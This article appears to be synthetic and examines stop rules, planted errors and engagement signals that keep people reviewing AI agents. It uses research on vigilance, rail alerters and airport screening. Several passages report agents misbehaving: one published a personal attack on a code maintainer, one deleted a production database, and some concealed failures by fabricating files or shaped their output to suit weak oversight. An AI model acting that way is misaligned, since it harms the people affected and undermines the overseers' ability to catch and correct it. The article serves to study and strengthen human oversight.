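# Stop rules and commitment devices that keep human reviewers engaged with autonomous AI

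## Why human review of AI agents lapses

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps, or produces many outputs, without a person starting each one. Software developers, the heaviest users so far, have agents write code, run commands on servers and answer comments from other programmers. The usual safeguard is a human reviewer, who is responsible for checking the agent's actions before or after they take effect. But agents work faster than people can read, and reviewers tend to stop reading. Stop rules and commitment devices respond to that lapse by halting the agent or cutting its permissions when the reviewer stops responding, falls behind or approves without looking. Trains and ships have carried such devices for decades, but their use with AI agents is new.

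The case of MJ Rathbun, an AI agent, shows how human review can lapse. Its anonymous operator used OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, to set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific code. Early in 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs, rejected one of its proposed changes. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character. The maintainer later published the operator's explanation on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to keep a public blog so that the operator could read about its work there instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the operator did not read the attack before it was published, responded to news of the backlash with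 one line advising the agent to act more professionally, and left it running for six more days.

Nobody can verify the operator's story. The maintainer estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. If the agent did act alone, its operator was still answering in messages of five to ten words, so a simple check for a person at the keyboard would have passed.

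A reviewer can also notice a problem too late. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when he realized that it had begun destroying his live website, including a database with years of course material. Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in Grigorev's newsletter alexeyondata, traces the loss to a command the agent ran in Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. He got the database back. A rule that halts an agent when nobody answers would not have helped him, because he was present while the agent was working.

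### The devices and how they relate

A *forcing function* is a design feature that prevents someone from continuing until they have done something required. For example, a microwave oven will not heat until its door is closed. A *commitment device* is an arrangement people make to remove or penalise a later choice they expect to find tempting, as when a saver locks money into an account until December. A *stop rule* is a condition, set in advance, under which a system halts an agent or cuts its permissions. For example, a rule might stop an agent from starting another change when forty are waiting unread.

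A rule that stops the agent when forty changes are waiting for review is a forcing function for the reviewer, because anyone who wants more work from the agent has to deal with those changes first. Whether the rule is also a commitment device depends on who can waive it and how easily. It is binding if raising the limit takes a colleague's agreement or a day's wait, but not if the developer who set it can raise it with a keystroke on a busy afternoon.

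Claude Code's permission prompts were a forcing function that users could easily bypass. In the original default setting, the agent asked before each action and did nothing until the user answered. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

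Two older devices are stop rules triggered by a person's inactivity. A *dead man's switch*, such as the bar on a lawnmower's handle, stops a machine unless a person keeps holding or renewing it. An *alerter* in a train cab sounds a warning after a period without driver activity and brakes the train if nobody responds. Stop rules for agents can also use other conditions, such as the size of the backlog of unreviewed output.

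### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. Although they were well trained and had every reason to try, they missed more and more blips as the watch went on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* relates that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

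In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's nearly uneventful task. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which occurred 12 times every 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements. Some watched for an hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

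*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, reports that people's accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly. Later researchers, using many other tasks, found that at least half of the final loss comes within the first 15 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

The conditions that reversed the decline matter more for designing stop rules than its size does. The half-hour break restored performance completely. In another condition, participants watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message. Having to listen for the phone lowered their performance overall, but detection rose sharply after the only message, which came an hour in and urged them to try harder. Briefing people to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect. *The vigilance decrement*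 (2025), a history of the field from Dalhousie University, describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. In these experiments, interruptions and rest worked better than telling people in advance to be alert.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Most of them frame the question with signal detection theory, which treats every event as giving the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well signals stand out:

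d′ = (average evidence from signals − average evidence from non-signals) ÷ standard deviation

The criterion is how much evidence observers require before they report a signal. Detections drop if sensitivity (d′) falls or the criterion rises. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory reported a rising criterion while Mackworth and Taylor reported a falling d′, and the disagreement remains unresolved. Observers may also stop looking for stretches of time, which produces data that resemble a mixture of lower d′ and a higher criterion.

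These would be different failures in someone reviewing an agent. A reviewer whose criterion has risen is still reading but hesitates to object, having seen nothing wrong for weeks. More frequent faults, including planted ones, ought to bring the criterion back down. A reviewer who has stopped looking needs an interruption.

Watching a pointer is very different from reading code, but one laboratory result carries over well. People detect fewer signals when the harmless events around them come faster, even when signals make up the same share of events, and a fast agent produces that kind of stream. However, in several experiments with complicated displays of 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, though participants missed many signals throughout. A stop rule for code review should therefore not treat Mackworth's half hour as a fixed limit.

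### Losing the ability to step in

Human review lapses partly because reviewers get bored. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation also takes away the competence a reviewer needs. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where computers handled routine control and operators watched and stepped in when something went wrong.

Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced. This matters most at takeover, when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer whom an agent calls in after two hours of unattended work has had no similar time to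 catch up.

She expected the problem to get worse with each generation of operators. Operators learn how a plant works by running it and seeing what their actions do. The monitors of her day had learned their skills this way before the plants had computers, but their successors would not have that experience. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training humans.

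Another problem she raises is harder to fix with training. A plant installs a computer because it can make decisions faster and use more information than the operator can, so the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A reviewer who skims a thousand-line change from a coding agent and thinks it "seems fine" is in the same position.

Bainbridge supported her argument with a handful of studies and no experiment of her own, but two of her remarks bear directly on stop rules. First, plants had long tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, and she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A forcing function therefore guarantees the action it requires, but not the attention that action was meant to ensure. Second, she thought that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple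 and cheap, and that the hard cases are systems such as aircraft in flight. Many coding agents are among the easy cases.

### Approval fatigue

Agents repeatedly ask their reviewers for permission, a difficulty that Mackworth's participants did not face. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that occurs when a system asks a person to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (an earlier figure was 93%). That rate alone is little evidence of fatigue, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive reviewer who rejects only dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of all commands.

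Anthropic tested whether reviewers would catch a planted error. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

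These figures should be discounted somewhat, because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and because the testers had no code of their own at stake. People guarding a real database may well look harder. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to discount, but unless the dangerous prompt was placed at random, the people who had got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Even so, the figures would have to be very wrong for step-by-step approval to look like a good safeguard. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real", though he has reservations about the automated replacement.

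The same users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them for a whole piece of work, but 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap is surely taste, since a person can dislike a plan that contains nothing dangerous. But it is evidence that users still care what the agent does and engage when its questions are rare and substantive.

### What experienced users do instead

People do give up approving every step, which is unsurprising given how badly it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10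 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Oversight may decline with familiarity because people stop checking an agent that has behaved well so far. Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that experienced users oversee the agent differently. Beginners who approve each action have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users' more frequent interruptions are a sign of active monitoring.

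The interruptions are some evidence for Anthropic's reading, but it is weak because counting interventions doesn't measure attention. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and a user who stops a frozen agent has not caught an error. In other cases users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input anyway, and that the default settings push beginners toward approving actions. The most experienced users in the data may also have differed from the average user from the start. The data on auto-approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had been running about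 five a day.

The study's other findings are mixed. Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that some of the lost interventions were not needed. Among outside customers who build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. A user watching one of those turns from start to finish would have to pay attention for longer than Mackworth's participants could before their attention declined.

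Both kinds of user are probably in the data. To separate them, someone would have to put a fault into work that is running on automatic approval and see who intervenes, which neither of Anthropic's studies did. Together, the studies support the narrower conclusion that a user who stops approving each step gives up a check that was catching little. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action and should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. That seems right, but being in a position to intervene does not help if nobody is watching, and Anthropic's data cannot show whether anyone is.

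### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the fullest pessimistic case in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They apply Bainbridge's irony to agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at weighing evidence and spotting problems. They become worse at judging the agent's output and rely more on shortcuts, which further reduces their practice.

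With AI agents, lapses in review can also affect training, which was not a risk in Bainbridge's plants. Developers train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by signals such as task completion and user disapproval. A tired reviewer may approve a doubtful plan because it reads smoothly, when an alert one would have withheld approval. If training treats that approval as success, it can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, and those make the next reviewer less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is not a reliable sign that the work is correct and well scrutinised.

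This argument has stronger evidence for its claim that people check AI output badly than for its claim that their skills suffer lasting damage. Experienced developers overseeing coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code which passes its tests is correct. Chatbot users mistake fluent style or the presence of citations for accuracy. The evidence on skills includes reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues themselves call initial evidence, and developers' own reports of finding the work stultifying. Much of this evidence also concerns people who use AI to do a task, while the argument is about people who oversee it. One person usually does both with coding agents, so the distinction is easy to miss, but it affects the remedy. Reviewers need regular work without the agent if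 lack of practice does the harm, and breaks if long hours of monitoring do.

The feedback loop is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential. Evidence supports some of its links. Users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and researchers have caught agents concealing failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. But there is no demonstration that tired approvals went into a training run and produced an agent whose work was harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and conclude that human feedback is not a reliable corrective. They are right, but this trend also weakens the case for the loop, because tired reviewers can do less to corrupt training when it uses less human approval.

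Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than anyone can adjust. The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but Anthropic's usage data suggest that people do adapt, largely by no longer approving actions, which may be sensible or may be the problem itself.

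Better explanations and logs can partly prevent lapses in review. But explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and reading them takes attention that reviewers are already running out of. No interface can prevent fatigue in a reviewer who has been working for six hours, so organisations also need rules about shifts and breaks.

The broadest objection is that better-aligned systems will make human oversight obsolete. Defenders of oversight reply that this would require advances nobody has demonstrated, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on user preferences can't make systems reliable enough if users prefer behavior that makes them less vigilant. The third point depends on the feedback loop between user preferences and training, but the first two do not.

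Mitchell and colleagues single out remedies that do not depend on the reviewer's judgement in the moment, such as enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors and later audits. They expect these to keep working as the reviewer's judgement degrades, but have not tested them on people overseeing agents. A stop rule belongs in the same group if the tired reviewer cannot switch it off.

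## How a system can tell that a reviewer is paying attention

No system can observe attention directly, so a stop rule that halts an agent when its reviewer stops paying attention has to rely on an *engagement signal*, which is anything the system treats as evidence that the reviewer is present and attending. Train alerters use movements of the controls. Software for reviewing agents could use logins, the time a reviewer spends on each change, how often they object, or whether they catch faults planted in the work.

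Most of these signals are better at revealing inattention than at confirming attention. If nobody has logged in since Friday, nobody has reviewed anything since then, but a reviewer who logged in this morning may have left soon after.

### Logins, button presses and ordinary activity

A login shows that someone with the right password opened a session. A button press in answer to a prompt such as "Are you still there?" shows that someone or something responded at that moment. A reviewer can easily pass both checks without paying attention, because browsers stay logged in for weeks, people click buttons while talking on the phone, and a short script can click the button every ten minutes.

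A system can monitor a person's ordinary activity, as US locomotives do, without requiring any extra effort. The federal rule on alerters, reproduced on the legal site FindLaw, lists six operations that reset the timer, including moving the throttle, the brake valve or the horn handle. It also requires a manual reset, since an engineer on a long run may have no reason to touch the controls. For someone reviewing code, the equivalent activity would be scrolling, opening files and typing, which shows that somebody is using the computer.

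Two American train collisions show how button presses and ordinary activity fail as signals.

### Sugar Valley: a reset that may not have woken the engineer

At about 3:13 a.m. on August 9, 1990, a Norfolk Southern freight train ran past a stop signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and hit an oncoming local freight train. Three crew members died. The engineer who ran the signal survived and told investigators that the alerter had gone off about midway through a siding and that he had reset it. The event recorder registered nothing more after he set the throttle to position 6, so the alerter should have gone off again about 60 seconds later. The train did not stop at the signal, which suggests that he responded to the alerter a second time.

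The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US rail accidents, thought the engineer might have reset the alerter in his sleep. According to its letter to the regulator (NTSB, 1991), a light on the alerter flickered for about 10 seconds before the alarm sounded, and a sleeper in a dark cab could perceive it through closed eyelids. Sleeping people can recognise a familiar signal and give a practised response, and here brushing the wiper switch would have been enough to reset the timer. This is a reconstruction, and the board's finding on the cause left open whether the engineer was asleep, distracted or inattentive.

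The board wanted an alerter that nobody could reset without thinking, and it asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the regulator, to explore the best design. The FRA awarded two development contracts. According to the NTSB (2007), the contractor thought the market was too small because the FRA had said it would support positive train separation, a technology that keeps trains apart automatically. In 1997 the FRA declined to spend more on the alerter.

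That same year an engineer near Delia, Kansas, probably fell asleep in a locomotive that had no alerter, and died when his train hit another. The NTSB (1999) then asked for a rule requiring a "cognitive alerter" on all locomotives running on lines without automatic train separation. The FRA replied that it now required passenger trains without such separation to have an alerter or a dead man's control. That requirement left out freight trains and didn't address engineers who reset an alerter by reflex. The board concluded that no cognitive alerter existed and closed its recommendation in 2002.

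By 2007 the board was less worried that engineers would reset alerters by reflex. It was investigating a collision at Anding, Mississippi, that had killed four people on two freight trains. The northbound train had no alerter. The board calculated that one would have gone off four or five times in the four minutes before the stop signal, because alarms come more often at higher speeds. It thought an engineer was unlikely to reset an alerter that often by reflex without becoming more aware.

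Nobody tested that judgement, and evidence from approval prompts gives some reason to doubt it. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, testers who had answered 50 or more prompts were the least likely to refuse it. They were awake, unlike the engineer at Sugar Valley, but answering prompts repeatedly did not seem to make them more attentive.

A more demanding reset has its own drawbacks. The board noted that older alerters had intruded on engineers' work and that engineers had often tampered with them. Similarly, a reviewer who must solve a puzzle every ten minutes has a strong incentive to find a script that solves it.

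### Hoxie: a horn that reset the alerter

An alerter can fail to catch an inattentive crew even when no one has tampered with it, as happened at Hoxie, Arkansas. At 2:28 a.m. on August 17, 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train passed a signal to slow down and then a signal to stop, and collided head-on with a northbound train, killing the southbound engineer and conductor. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* concludes that both had fallen asleep and names the train's automatic horn as a contributing factor.

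US trains must sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one when approaching a public road crossing. The engineer could press a foot pedal to start a *horn sequencer*, which repeated the pattern until he pressed the pedal again. According to the trade magazine ISHN, each blast reset the alerter as if the engineer had sounded the horn by hand.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) reports that the engineer started the sequencer nearly five minutes before the collision and that it ran for just over four minutes. He moved the throttle once during that time. At the train's speed of 45 mph, the alerter should have sounded after 53 seconds without activity. The FRA found two intervals in which it could have sounded. The NTSB counted at least three missed warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Automatic horn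 may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash*. The FRA could not determine whether a warning would have prevented the collision.

The last minute suggests that better wiring would not have solved the whole problem. The engineer switched the horn off 44 seconds before impact, which was 9 seconds too late for the alerter to sound again. This was a real human action, even though he was failing to respond to the signals, so an alerter that counted only human actions would still have been silent for those 44 seconds.

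Union Pacific had 40 locomotives of this series, which had left the factory with this wiring more than 20 years earlier. Such a fault is hard to notice in service, because the alerter is silent whether a machine or an attentive engineer keeps resetting it.

The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that alerters had been "acting from automated events as if they had been human inputs" (*NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2016). The board urgently recommended that the FRA revise its rules as needed to prohibit automatic resets, and that it urge every railroad to look for them (*NTSB issues rail recommendations to help prevent reset of 'alerters'*, Safety+Health).

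The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) believed its rule already prohibited resets from the later blasts of an automatic horn sequence, because the rule refers to movement of the horn handle and a person triggers only the first blast. But the rule did not apply to older freight locomotives until January 1, 2017, so the FRA recommended that railroads check their fleets before then. Union Pacific had already modified its 40 locomotives. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01, Enforcement Guidance for requiring a manual reset* also gave FRA inspectors guidance on enforcing the rule.

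A developer's computer can easily contain the equivalent of a horn sequencer, such as a script that clicks "approve", an extension that keeps a session alive, or an AI assistant that sorts notifications and marks them as read. People install these for convenience, as railroads did with the sequencer. If a stop rule counts these tools' output as reviewer activity, the reviewer can be away for a week without triggering it.

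The remedy is to count only input that demonstrably comes from a person, through a channel that neither the agent nor the reviewer's other software can use. A tap on a separate hardware key would qualify, though it proves only that someone is present, as the Sugar Valley engineer was, and not that they are paying attention. It also makes sense to test the rule the way the FRA wanted railroads to test their alerters. The reviewer leaves the desk with everything running, and a colleague times how long the system takes to react. If it never reacts, something other than the reviewer is resetting the timer.

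An AI tool can still approve some things, and an automated check may well be more reliable than a tired human. But the system should log these approvals as a machine's and should not let them restart a timer meant to measure human attention.

### Time, disagreement and requests for evidence

Other signals come from the reviewing itself. Mitchell and colleagues list several under "behavioural monitoring", starting with how long a reviewer spends on each item. They suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that do not rise when the agent's work gets more complicated.

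Very short review times can prove inattention, since nobody can read a thousand-line change in 20 seconds. Long times are much weaker evidence of attention, because a reviewer can leave the window open while doing something else, and a script can be set to wait for any length of time. Forcing people to take longer doesn't help much either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier research in which making people search for longer did not reduce their misses on a difficult task.

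The rate of disagreement is how often the reviewer rejects or changes what the agent proposes. If it falls, the reviewer may be growing compliant or the agent may be improving. Improvement is plausible, since interventions inside Anthropic fell while the agent was succeeding more often. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether disagreement also falls as the work gets more complex, which would be harder to explain by improvement in the agent. Reviewers can also inflate the rate by raising trivial objections, such as to a variable name, to look engaged.

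They also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, for example by opening the logs before approving a change to a payment system. This idea is their own, and they have not tested it. It seems a better signal than time, because asking a specific question usually requires some understanding of the change. But a reviewer can click "show details" without reading them or use another AI tool to write the question, and a reviewer who knows the payment system well may have nothing to ask.

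Another of their untested proposals is for the system to track whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue. Such a change might mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues themselves raise two objections to all such monitoring, one of which is that it is workplace surveillance. A firm may collect data on tired reviewers to give them breaks, and later use it in their performance reviews. This objection is strongest against continuous recording of keystrokes, eye movements or faces, and there is little sign that such recording would fix the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mention an experiment that filmed people while they searched for targets. Being filmed improved their detection overall, but did not reduce the extra misses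 that occur when targets are rare.

The other objection is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people try to hit it. Reviewers who know that approvals under 30 seconds trigger a warning will start approving at 31 seconds, much as drivers learn when a reminder is due. Keeping the scores out of pay and promotion decisions would reduce the pressure to game them but cannot remove it, because the scores can still stop the agent. A developer with a deadline wants to avoid that and will learn how.

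### Planted errors and the airport model

A planted error is a known fault that someone puts into the work so the system can record whether the reviewer catches it. Unlike time or disagreement, this test has a right answer, so it measures whether the reviewer is reviewing effectively and not just looking busy. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries and suggest that missed ones could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

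Airports have used planted errors on a large scale. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Many countries require the system. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under European Union rules at many airports, a screener who catches too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. This is a stop rule based on planted errors, although it halts the reviewer while the bags keep moving. It also shows that the worry about surveillance is realistic, since individual screeners can be kept from working because of their scores.

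Screeners can pass the test without looking for weapons if the fake images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from their own airport. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Another problem, found in 26%, was an implausible scenario; screeners gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Overall, 34% of images had at least one of these problems, with a rate of 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags.

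Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images look realistic. That seems fair for keeping screeners alert, but more doubtful for estimating how many real weapons they would catch. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fake threats. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among baggage screeners as high as 95%. The two figures come from different tests and cannot be compared directly, but a firm would be unwise to assume that a reviewer who catches 88% of planted faults also catches 88% of real ones.

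Planted faults in code will have giveaways too. If one program generates them all, they may share a style, and reviewers will tell each other what to look for. A reviewer can also run an AI tool that finds the planted fault and reports it. The score then measures the reviewer and the tool together, so the firm can use it to check whether faults get through, but not whether a person is reading.

A more serious difference from airports is that a fault planted in code can reach customers if the reviewer misses it. The gun exists only in the picture, so a screener who misses it endangers nobody. The safest approach is to alter only what the reviewer sees, as airports do and as Anthropic did in its experiment. For code, the system could show the reviewer an altered copy and delete it once the reviewer has decided. Someone would then properly review the original, since approval of the altered copy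 is little evidence about the original.

Some faults only make sense in a shared codebase, where other people and agents may copy them before anyone removes them. A firm that plants such faults should list them and have an automatic check block every release while any listed fault remains in the code. The check should fail closed, blocking the release if it cannot read the list.

### Why people miss rare targets

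Planted items might improve attention as well as measure it, because people are worse at finding rare things. In the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and professional baggage screeners show the same effect. Chen and Howe put the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 per 100,000, far below one in a hundred.

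Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets, and more than one may be right. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people searching baggage X-rays inspect fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare. They also become more reluctant to report a target, which lowers both their false alarms and their hits. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people's minds wander more often when there is little to find.

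*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which people became reluctant to report targets when targets were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. A long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers apparently teaches people to expect nothing. Code reviewers get this kind of feedback whenever they approve a change and nothing breaks. If the laboratory result carries over, people who review an agent that works well will learn to approve its changes with little scrutiny.

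### Whether planting helps

Planted faults make faults less rare, so they ought to help. Wolfe and colleagues tested this with simulated baggage, in an experiment Chen and Howe summarise. People searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. The experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these, in which half contained a target and people got feedback. People then did as well on the rare targets as on the common ones. They also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell targets from harmless items (the d′ of signal detection theory) stayed about the same. Two later studies, with professional baggage screeners and with cytologists who check cervical cells for cancer, found that bursts improved d′. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

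Becker and colleagues tried scattering single planted targets through a search task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real displays, one in ten of which contained a T. For 50 of the students, the experimenters scattered 50 extra displays among the real ones. These always contained a T, and the students learned afterwards where it was. The other 52 students got 50 extra displays in a single burst, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the extra displays, and raised almost no extra false alarms. Scattering required many extra displays, one for every five real ones.

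The later experiments show that the benefit depends on which targets are planted. People searched for either a T or an O. When every planted letter was a T, they got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os, and the reverse held when every planted letter was an O. When 80% of the planted letters were the same, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an eye-tracking experiment, people looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often, but they did not inspect more items than they did without planted letters.

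So the plants mostly taught people what to look for. A firm that plants only password leaks should expect its reviewers to get better at spotting password leaks, and perhaps at nothing else. Plants don't have to match the real faults exactly, since the bursts used by Wolfe and colleagues contained different guns and knives from the real trials and still worked. They also found that frequently showing people one kind of tool helped them find a rare tool, but frequently showing them a water bottle did not help them find a rare gun. The obvious source of plants is therefore real faults from the firm's own past, covering as many types as possible.

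Becker and colleagues recommend telling people about the plants they miss, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. People who got feedback detected 75% of targets, compared with 68% for people who didn't. The difference was about as large in the block without any plants, where nobody got feedback, so the two groups may have differed regardless of feedback. Telling people still seems sensible, because a plant can't change a reviewer's expectations if the reviewer never notices it.

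The least encouraging result comes from Chen and Howe's research on breast cancer screening. In Australia, two radiologists read each scan. Chen and Howe tested whether one reader could do as well by using the time saved to look at extra images with fake tumours. Their participants were not radiologists, and the images were artificial, first letters and then blurred discs. Adding images with fake targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, people took an average of 23 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without the added images, but the evidence that they had become better at distinguishing targets from non-targets was weak. In the second, hits and false alarms both rose, while d′, a measure of that ability, stayed about the same. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical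 trial.

The study compared plants with a second reader, not with a single reader working alone, which is how most developers oversee an agent. It also had only 14 first readers. The result is a reason to doubt that plants can replace a second reviewer, but it does not show that plants are useless.

The difference in false alarms probably reflects the tasks. A T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it, while blurred and sharp discs on a noisy background are easy to confuse. Reviewing code is more like the disc task, so reviewers who expect more faults will report some that don't exist, and somebody will have to spend time on those objections.

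Evidence from real workplaces is hard to get. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with threat image projection than at airports without it, and found the work more engaging, but the performance data are classified. The case for planting test threats is stronger as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them.

### What a score of 14 out of 20 shows

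Suppose a firm plants 20 errors over a month and a reviewer catches 14 of them, or 70%. The true detection rate, meaning the share this reviewer would catch over a very large number of similar plants, could be quite different. A standard way to find the plausible range is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of plants and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

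If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 faults, the range for their true catch rate is 48% to 85%, so the firm cannot tell whether they miss half the faults or about one in seven. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would score 14 or worse about one time in five, and one with a true catch rate of 50% would score 14 or better about one time in seventeen.

Firmer conclusions need many more plants. The figures below use the usual 95% confidence, and the last two rows assume the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

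| What the firm wants to establish | Plants needed |
|---|---|
| A rate near 70%, to within 10 percentage points either way | about 81 |
| A rate near 70%, to within 5 percentage points either way | about 323 |
| That a reviewer whose true rate is 70% falls short of an 80% standard | about 137 |
| That a reviewer has slipped from 70% to 50% | about 93 before and 93 after |

If one in twenty changes is a plant, a reviewer who reads 40 changes a day sees two plants a day. Seeing 81 plants takes eight working weeks, and the reviewer's attention may have changed several times by then. The calculation also assumes that the plants are equally hard to spot and resemble real faults, and adding more plants will not correct for a set that is too easy.

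Pooling results across reviewers helps if the firm mainly wants to know whether review works as a safeguard. Ten reviewers with 20 plants each provide 200 plants, enough to estimate a team catch rate near 70% to within about 6 percentage points. The firm also avoids ranking individuals on too little evidence, which partly answers the objection about surveillance.

A stop rule needs far fewer plants, because it only has to catch a reviewer who has stopped reading. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of plants would miss five in a row about once in 400 runs of five (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024), while one who approves everything unread would do so every time. If a halt causes little disruption, the firm could act after three misses in a row. A reviewer who catches 90% of plants would miss all three about once in 1,000 runs of three, and one who catches half would do so once in eight.

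## Setting the limit by time, exposure or backlog

A stop rule needs an engagement signal and a limit on how long an agent may run without that signal, or how much unreviewed work it may leave, before the system halts it. The simplest limit is a fixed timer, which ships use for their bridge alarms. The timer can also shorten as the machine speeds up, as it does in train alerters. Other rules cap the number of unreviewed items, or their combined value or risk. A system can also halt an agent after an AI reviewer has refused several of its requests, but that trigger depends on the agent's behaviour rather than the human's attention.

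| Trigger | What it bounds | What it leaves unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | How long the agent runs without a sign of the reviewer | How much it produces in that time |
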